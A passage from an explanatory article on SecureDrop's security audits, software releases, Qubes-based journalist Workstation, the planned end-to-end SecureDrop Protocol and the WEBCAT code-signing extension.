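The Foundation kept this promise for version 0.3, except for the code written after the audit. Hiring iSEC a second time did not break it, because 0.3.4 was a minor release and the policy did not require an audit for it. The consultants already knew the code, which saved time, but a new team might have noticed things they had got used to.

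After that, audits became much rarer. The version number went from 0.3.4 in July 2015 to 2.9.0 in 2024, and the SecureDrop manual lists only one audit in between. Leviathan Security carried it out in late 2018 for Sofwerx, an organisation that finds technology for US Special Operations Command, not for the Foundation. In 2015 the Foundation had given 0.2 and 0.3 as examples of major releases, and by that standard it did not keep the pledge. In the manual, the Foundation now promises an audit before "major code changes", which gives it more room to decide when one is due.

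The Foundation calls 7ASecurity's audit the sixth. The first five were the Washington review, one audit by Cure53, two by iSEC and one by Leviathan. The Foundation did not commission two of these. The count excludes the audits of the SecureDrop Workstation by Include Security (2018) and Trail of Bits (2020), and X41 D-Sec's *Review of SecureDrop Workstation* (2026), which did not cover the server.

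### Why the totals do not show a trend

| Audit | Effort | Main subject | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure53, 2013 | 3 testers, 5 days | Web application | 7 medium, 6 low |
| iSEC, 2014 | Several weeks | Full stack | 10 issues, 2 of them high |
| iSEC, 2015 | 4 person-weeks, plus unpaid help | Changes since the 2014 audit | 1 medium, 2 low, 7 informational |
| 7ASecurity, 2024 | 7 auditors, 52 working days | Servers, code and package distribution | 1 medium, 2 low; 15 recommendations |

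SecureDrop's apparent decline in 2014 and steady improvement afterwards may partly reflect differences between the audits. iSEC found the two high-severity weaknesses in 2014 after the Foundation had asked it to look beyond the web application, so both weaknesses may well have been there when Cure53 tested. Each firm also started from code that earlier auditors had helped to clean up, and Cure53 left known problems out of its count.

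The firms did not sort their findings in the same way, either. 7ASecurity's total of one medium vulnerability leaves out six medium-rated recommendations, at least some of which Cure53 would probably have counted as weaknesses. For example, all four audits criticised the servers' firewall rules. In 2013, Cure53 rated the unrestricted outgoing traffic medium. In 2014, iSEC found that the rules still let some kinds of traffic go to any server, and in 2015 it rated their permissive default setting informational. 7ASecurity smuggled data out through the system that looks up internet addresses. It also rated the rules medium, although they had become stricter since 2013, but it listed the problem as a recommendation rather than a vulnerability.

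A rating also depends on whose risk the auditors consider. The OSSEC flaw was rated informational for SecureDrop, but could be serious for an organisation that sends the same messages over an open network. iSEC's general scale rates a flaw high if it affects many users and medium if it puts an individual user's information at risk, although exposing one individual could be the worst possible outcome for SecureDrop.

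Finally, an audit with a fixed budget ends when the time runs out, even if the testers haven't found everything. Salas and Leon described theirs as "best effort" within the time available, and 7ASecurity recommended a bigger budget for future audits so that testers could try more complex attacks.

In October 2017, SecureDrop's own engineers found a vulnerability in the way the installer downloaded supporting software onto a new server. None of the four earlier outside audits had reported it, either because the auditors missed it or because it was introduced after the last audit, more than two years earlier. The lead developer, Jen Helsby, said there was no evidence that anyone else had known about the bug. The Intercept still set up its server again with new encryption keys and a new onion address, and advised existing sources to create new accounts, as its article *Why We Reinstalled SecureDrop*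 (2017) explains.

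## Releases, the new journalist workstation and the planned encryption protocol

SecureDrop's code is public on GitHub under version 3 of the GNU Affero General Public License, which lets anyone use and change the software. Anyone who runs a changed version as a website must offer the changed code to its visitors, so a newsroom that modified SecureDrop would have to offer its code to its sources.

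Newsrooms' SecureDrop servers install updates overnight, so few newsrooms need to handle the code themselves. The developers sign every release with a private key, and the servers accept only packages with a valid signature. An attacker who stole the key and also broke into the distribution server could have malicious code running in newsrooms within a day or so.

The SecureDrop team will start signing releases with a new key in early 2027. They announced the change in September 2026 and called it routine, since the current key dates from 2021. They generated the new key on an offline computer and gave copies to a few maintainers in person. They also signed it with the current key, so anyone who trusts the current key can check that the new one comes from the same people.

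A large enough quantum computer could forge signatures made with the new key. The team thinks switching to quantum-resistant signatures can wait, because the operating systems SecureDrop depends on do not yet support them. Protecting encrypted messages is more urgent, since someone can record them now and decrypt them years later.

### Releases that changed the foundations

Most releases fix bugs or update other software. SecureDrop's *Releases*, the project's own notes, and later announcements include these larger changes since 2019:

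| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 1.0.0 | Support for version 3 onion services |
| March 2021 | 1.8.0 | Support for Ubuntu 20.04, a version of Linux |
| Mid-2021 | 2.0.0 | End of support for version 2 onion services |
| November 2023 | 2.7.0 | Sequoia replaces GnuPG on the server |
| June 2024 | 2.9.0 | Defence against floods of connections |
| April and May 2025 | 2.12.4 to 2.12.8 | Automatic move to Ubuntu 24.04 |
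| April 2026 | 2.15.0 | Server support for a new journalists' app |
| October 2026 | 2.16.2 | Latest server release as of early December 2026 |

Version 2 onion services used 1024-bit RSA keys, which had become too weak. The relays that helped visitors find an onion service could also collect its address, even if the owner had kept it private. Version 3 fixes both problems, but its addresses have 56 characters instead of 16. Newsrooms had to publish new addresses and sources had to find them, so the developers spread the change over almost two years. SecureDrop started warning newsrooms about the old version in July 2020 and dropped it the next year, according to *2.0.0*, SecureDrop's planning page for that release.

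SecureDrop's server originally used GnuPG for encryption, which is written in C, a language prone to memory-corruption flaws. SecureDrop later switched the server to Sequoia, which is written in Rust, a language that prevents most of these flaws. The journalists' computers could keep using GnuPG because both programs follow the OpenPGP standard.

The defence in version 2.9.0 addresses part of the flooding problem the Washington researchers raised. When too many connection requests arrive, Tor can require each visitor's computer to solve a puzzle before connecting. This delays a source a little, but an attacker who opens thousands of connections has to solve thousands of puzzles. New installations use the defence by default, but existing newsrooms had to switch it on, according to SecureDrop (2024). The defence does little against someone who slowly fills the disk with a few very large files.

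In 2025, the developers replaced the operating system on newsrooms' servers because support for Ubuntu 20.04 was about to end. Earlier migrations had required downtime and a full reinstallation, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. This time, SecureDrop's *Upgrade from 2.11.1 to 2.12.0* gave administrators until 15 April to start the upgrade themselves. After that, the developers triggered it remotely in stages. SecureDrop's *Releases* shows that the automatic upgrade covered all Application Servers on 5 May and all Monitor Servers by 8 May, after steps of 20% and 40%.

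The first of these upgrades changed the version number only from 2.12.3 to 2.12.4, as the developer legoktm (2025) points out in *The point release that upgrades your entire OS*. Most newsrooms did not have to do anything.

A mistake in the installer led to a security fix in 2026. According to SecureDrop's *Upgrade from 2.16.0 to 2.16.1*, the installer may have copied credentials for reaching onion services to the Monitor Server, where they did not belong. The problem affected only newsrooms that had turned off alerts for journalists and had run the installer since December 2025.

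### Several computers in one laptop

The Secure Viewing Station is slow to use, hard to keep updated and tempting to bypass. The SecureDrop Workstation is the developers' solution. It lets journalists download, decrypt and open submissions on one laptop, which updates itself over the internet.

The laptop runs Qubes OS, an operating system that divides a computer into virtual machines, or "qubes". Each qube works like a separate computer with its own files and memory. The hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the qubes, keeps them apart, and rules determine which operations one qube may request from another.

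When a journalist downloads a submission, a proxy qube contacts the newsroom's server through Tor. It passes the encrypted file to another qube, which contains the journalist's app and has no network connection. The private key is in a separate offline qube, which decrypts files for the app without sharing the key. To display the document, the laptop creates a new offline qube and destroys it when the journalist is done. Printing and copying to USB sticks happen in other disposable qubes.

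A malicious document opens on the same machine as the private key on the Secure Viewing Station, but on the Workstation it opens in an offline qube without the key or other sources' files. However, the Workstation laptop is online. An attacker who gets out of the qube, through a flaw in the hypervisor or a mistake in the rules, may be able to reach both the key and the internet. Software alone could not connect a viewing station to the internet if it had no wireless hardware.

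The developers fixed a mistake of this kind on 17 November 2026, in SecureDrop Workstation 1.9.1. When a journalist plugs in a USB stick or printer, the laptop connects it to a disposable qube. According to SecureDrop's *Advisory*, the rules were too loose, so an attacker who had already taken over that qube could also access a webcam, a Bluetooth adapter or any other connected device. The qube was supposed to be offline, but the attacker might have used such a device to send data out or to stay on the laptop after a restart.

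A security researcher reported the flaw through the project's bug bounty programme and received $2,000. The developers knew of no attacks that used it. It scored 6.3 out of 10, or medium, on the standard severity scale, but the developers treated it as high because confidentiality matters so much to SecureDrop. They advised administrators to install the fix and disable unneeded devices in the laptop's BIOS, the settings that apply before the operating system starts. Disabling these devices restores a little of the hardware separation that the Workstation gave up.

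The Workstation is probably safer for a newsroom that would otherwise delay updates or skip the air gap. The case for switching to it is weaker for a newsroom that strictly follows the old procedure and expects an attacker who can break out of Qubes.

The original journalists' app began as a prototype, and its architecture made new features slow to build, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. In July 2025 the team started to rewrite it as SecureDrop Inbox, using Electron, a framework for building desktop apps with web technology. The first release, in 2026, added full-text search and downloads that journalists can pause (Freedom of the Press Foundation, *SecureDrop Inbox 1.0.0 released*). Electron contains a whole browser engine, so the developers also have to keep up with its updates. SecureDrop Inbox 1.8.0, from 3 December 2026, moved to a newer version of Electron.

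### Three audits of the Workstation

The Foundation counts three independent audits of the Workstation. Include Security did the first in 2018, and Trail of Bits followed in December 2020 with eight weeks of work. Trail of Bits found no way for an attacker to compromise the Workstation directly from the internet. It listed 26 issues: one of high severity, six medium, seven low and twelve informational.

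The high-severity issue was that the app saved downloaded submissions wherever on the laptop the server specified. An attacker who controlled the server could have placed files elsewhere in the app's qube. Three of the medium issues also involved excessive trust between qubes. For example, the qube for exporting files could unpack an archive into places where it should not have had write access. Another flaw could have changed which program opened a given type of file. This mattered because the Workstation depends on documents opening only in disposable qubes.

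X41 D-Sec, a German firm, audited a preliminary version of the Inbox in February 2026. *Code Audit of SecureDrop Electron Application* (Femmer and Sesterhenn, 2026) describes 16 person-days of work on the app's roughly 20,000 lines of code and on the way the qubes communicate. It lists four vulnerabilities, one medium and three low, including one that the auditors later downgraded from low to informational. They also upgraded a different issue to low at the Foundation's request, so the final count was one medium and two low, the same as the initial count.

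Two of these concern the proxy qube. The server's messages to the app were unsigned, so an attacker who took over the proxy could change or delete data on its way to the journalist and pose as a source. The attacker could also read the journalist's replies, probably by substituting their own encryption key for the source's. Old submissions would have stayed safe, and X41 thought the proxy would be very difficult to take over. The Freedom of the Press Foundation has put off the fix because it also requires changes to the server.

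The third vulnerability was in printing. Documents from different sources printed in one session all passed through the same qube, so a malicious document could have altered the others. The developers moved printing to a separate disposable qube, which solved part of the problem. They plan to clean documents with Dangerzone, a tool that turns suspicious files into safe PDFs, before printing them.

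The results look better than those of 2020, but the two audits are hard to compare. Trail of Bits had more time and tested an earlier app. X41 excluded flaws in Qubes OS and Electron from its audit, and a flaw in Qubes could defeat the whole separation. Femmer and Sesterhenn also recommended an audit of the Application Server's code, because a break-in there would do the most damage.

### Encryption on the sender's device

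The server's main weakness is that it receives every submission in readable form, and the Workstation cannot fix this. X41 also noted this weakness, and added that SecureDrop has no remedy if someone steals the Submission Key and no barriers between journalists. The Foundation considers these limits of SecureDrop's basic architecture. It hopes to overcome them with the SecureDrop Protocol, which it is developing with the university ETH Zurich.

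With the new protocol, a source's browser encrypts messages for the journalists, a journalist's device encrypts replies for the source, and the server stores only the encrypted versions. The encryption combines a conventional method with a quantum-resistant one, so an attacker would have to break both to read a message.

Berra and colleagues also want to leave as little evidence against a source as possible. The source's device stores nothing between visits, because the browser can recompute the source's keys from a secret passphrase. However, anyone else who learns the passphrase can presumably compute the same keys and decrypt any replies still on the server. The messages are also deniable. A journalist can check that a message comes from the same source as before, but cannot prove this to anyone else, because the journalist could have forged the message.

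A server normally has to identify recipients to deliver their messages. The new protocol has no accounts, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Introducing SecureDrop Protocol*, so recipients have to find their messages without identifying themselves to the server. The Foundation's public prototype does this with Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a standard method for agreeing on a shared secret. Each recipient has a secret number f and publishes F = g^f, where g is a fixed starting value in a mathematical group. Computing F from f is easy but, as far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer cannot feasibly compute f from F.

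The sender chooses a random number x and attaches two values to the encrypted message:

X = g^x and Z = F^x

When someone asks for messages, the server chooses a new random number s. For every stored message, it computes:

Q = X^s and K = Z^s

It then encrypts the message's identification number with K and sends the result together with Q. The recipient raises each Q to the power of f. If the message is theirs, they get the right key:

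Q^f = g^(x·s·f) = Z^s = K

The recipient can then decrypt the identification number and download the message. For messages meant for other people, the calculation gives a useless key. The server sends the same list to every recipient, so sending it does not reveal which entries each recipient can decrypt.

The server still has to store and deliver the messages, so whoever runs it can count them, record when they arrive and see when someone downloads one. They can also delete messages or refuse to deliver them. Tor still has to hide the network addresses of senders and recipients. Someone with a quantum computer that could break Diffie–Hellman could learn whom each message was for, although the quantum-resistant encryption would still protect its contents.

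Berra and colleagues analysed the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a simplified model in which the attacker controls the network but cannot break the encryption. This can reveal mistakes in the order and content of messages. They also wrote game-based proofs, which do not assume that the encryption is perfect. In such a game, an attacker might try to guess which of two people a message is for. The proof shows that an attacker who does noticeably better than chance could also break one of the underlying cryptographic methods, which experts believe to be secure.

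These proofs apply to the design, so a programming mistake could still undo the protection. They also do not cover malware on a source's computer or surveillance of Tor traffic.

The team's benchmarks showed practical performance in a browser. Each time someone checks for mail, the prototype makes three calculations per stored message, two on the server and one on the recipient's side. A newsroom with 1,000 stored messages would therefore need 3,000 calculations per check. Deleting old messages would improve speed as well as security.

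End-to-end encryption could let newsrooms use cloud servers instead of buying and maintaining their own, because the cloud company would have only encrypted messages to hand over to a court. This could make SecureDrop affordable for smaller newsrooms, but they would lose some of the legal benefit of keeping the server on their own premises.

The protocol is not yet in use. Berra and colleagues published their analysis in July 2026, and the Foundation planned to begin integrating the protocol into SecureDrop that year.

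### Code from a server that nobody should have to trust

The new protocol would keep the server from reading messages, but a source's browser would normally get the encryption code from that same server. Someone who controlled the server could send one source a modified page that copied each message before encrypting it. Other visitors would receive the genuine page, so the change would probably go unnoticed. Desktop apps are less vulnerable to this attack because users can all install the same signed file and keep it, whereas a website sends its code again on each visit.

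The Foundation is developing WEBCAT, a browser extension, to deal with this problem. A site's owner registers the site and specifies whose signatures browsers should accept. The developers then sign a list of fingerprints, one for each file in the web application. The extension checks the files from the server against this list and blocks the page if they don't match. Public records of registrations and signatures make it harder to replace the approved code secretly. The Foundation intends WEBCAT for other websites too, and in *Help SecureDrop test WEBCAT Alpha* it asked people to try an early version.

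WEBCAT can confirm that the right people approved the code, but not that the code is safe. A malicious developer, or malware on a developer's laptop, could still get harmful code signed. Sources would also need the extension. The Tor Project advises against adding extensions to Tor Browser because they can make a user easier to recognise, so WEBCAT would work best if Tor Browser included it.

Sources who use the new protocol in a browser would also have to leave JavaScript on, which SecureDrop currently advises against. WEBCAT could restrict a registered site to approved code. But if a source followed a false address to an attacker's unregistered site, the attacker could run any JavaScript there, including code that exploits a browser flaw.
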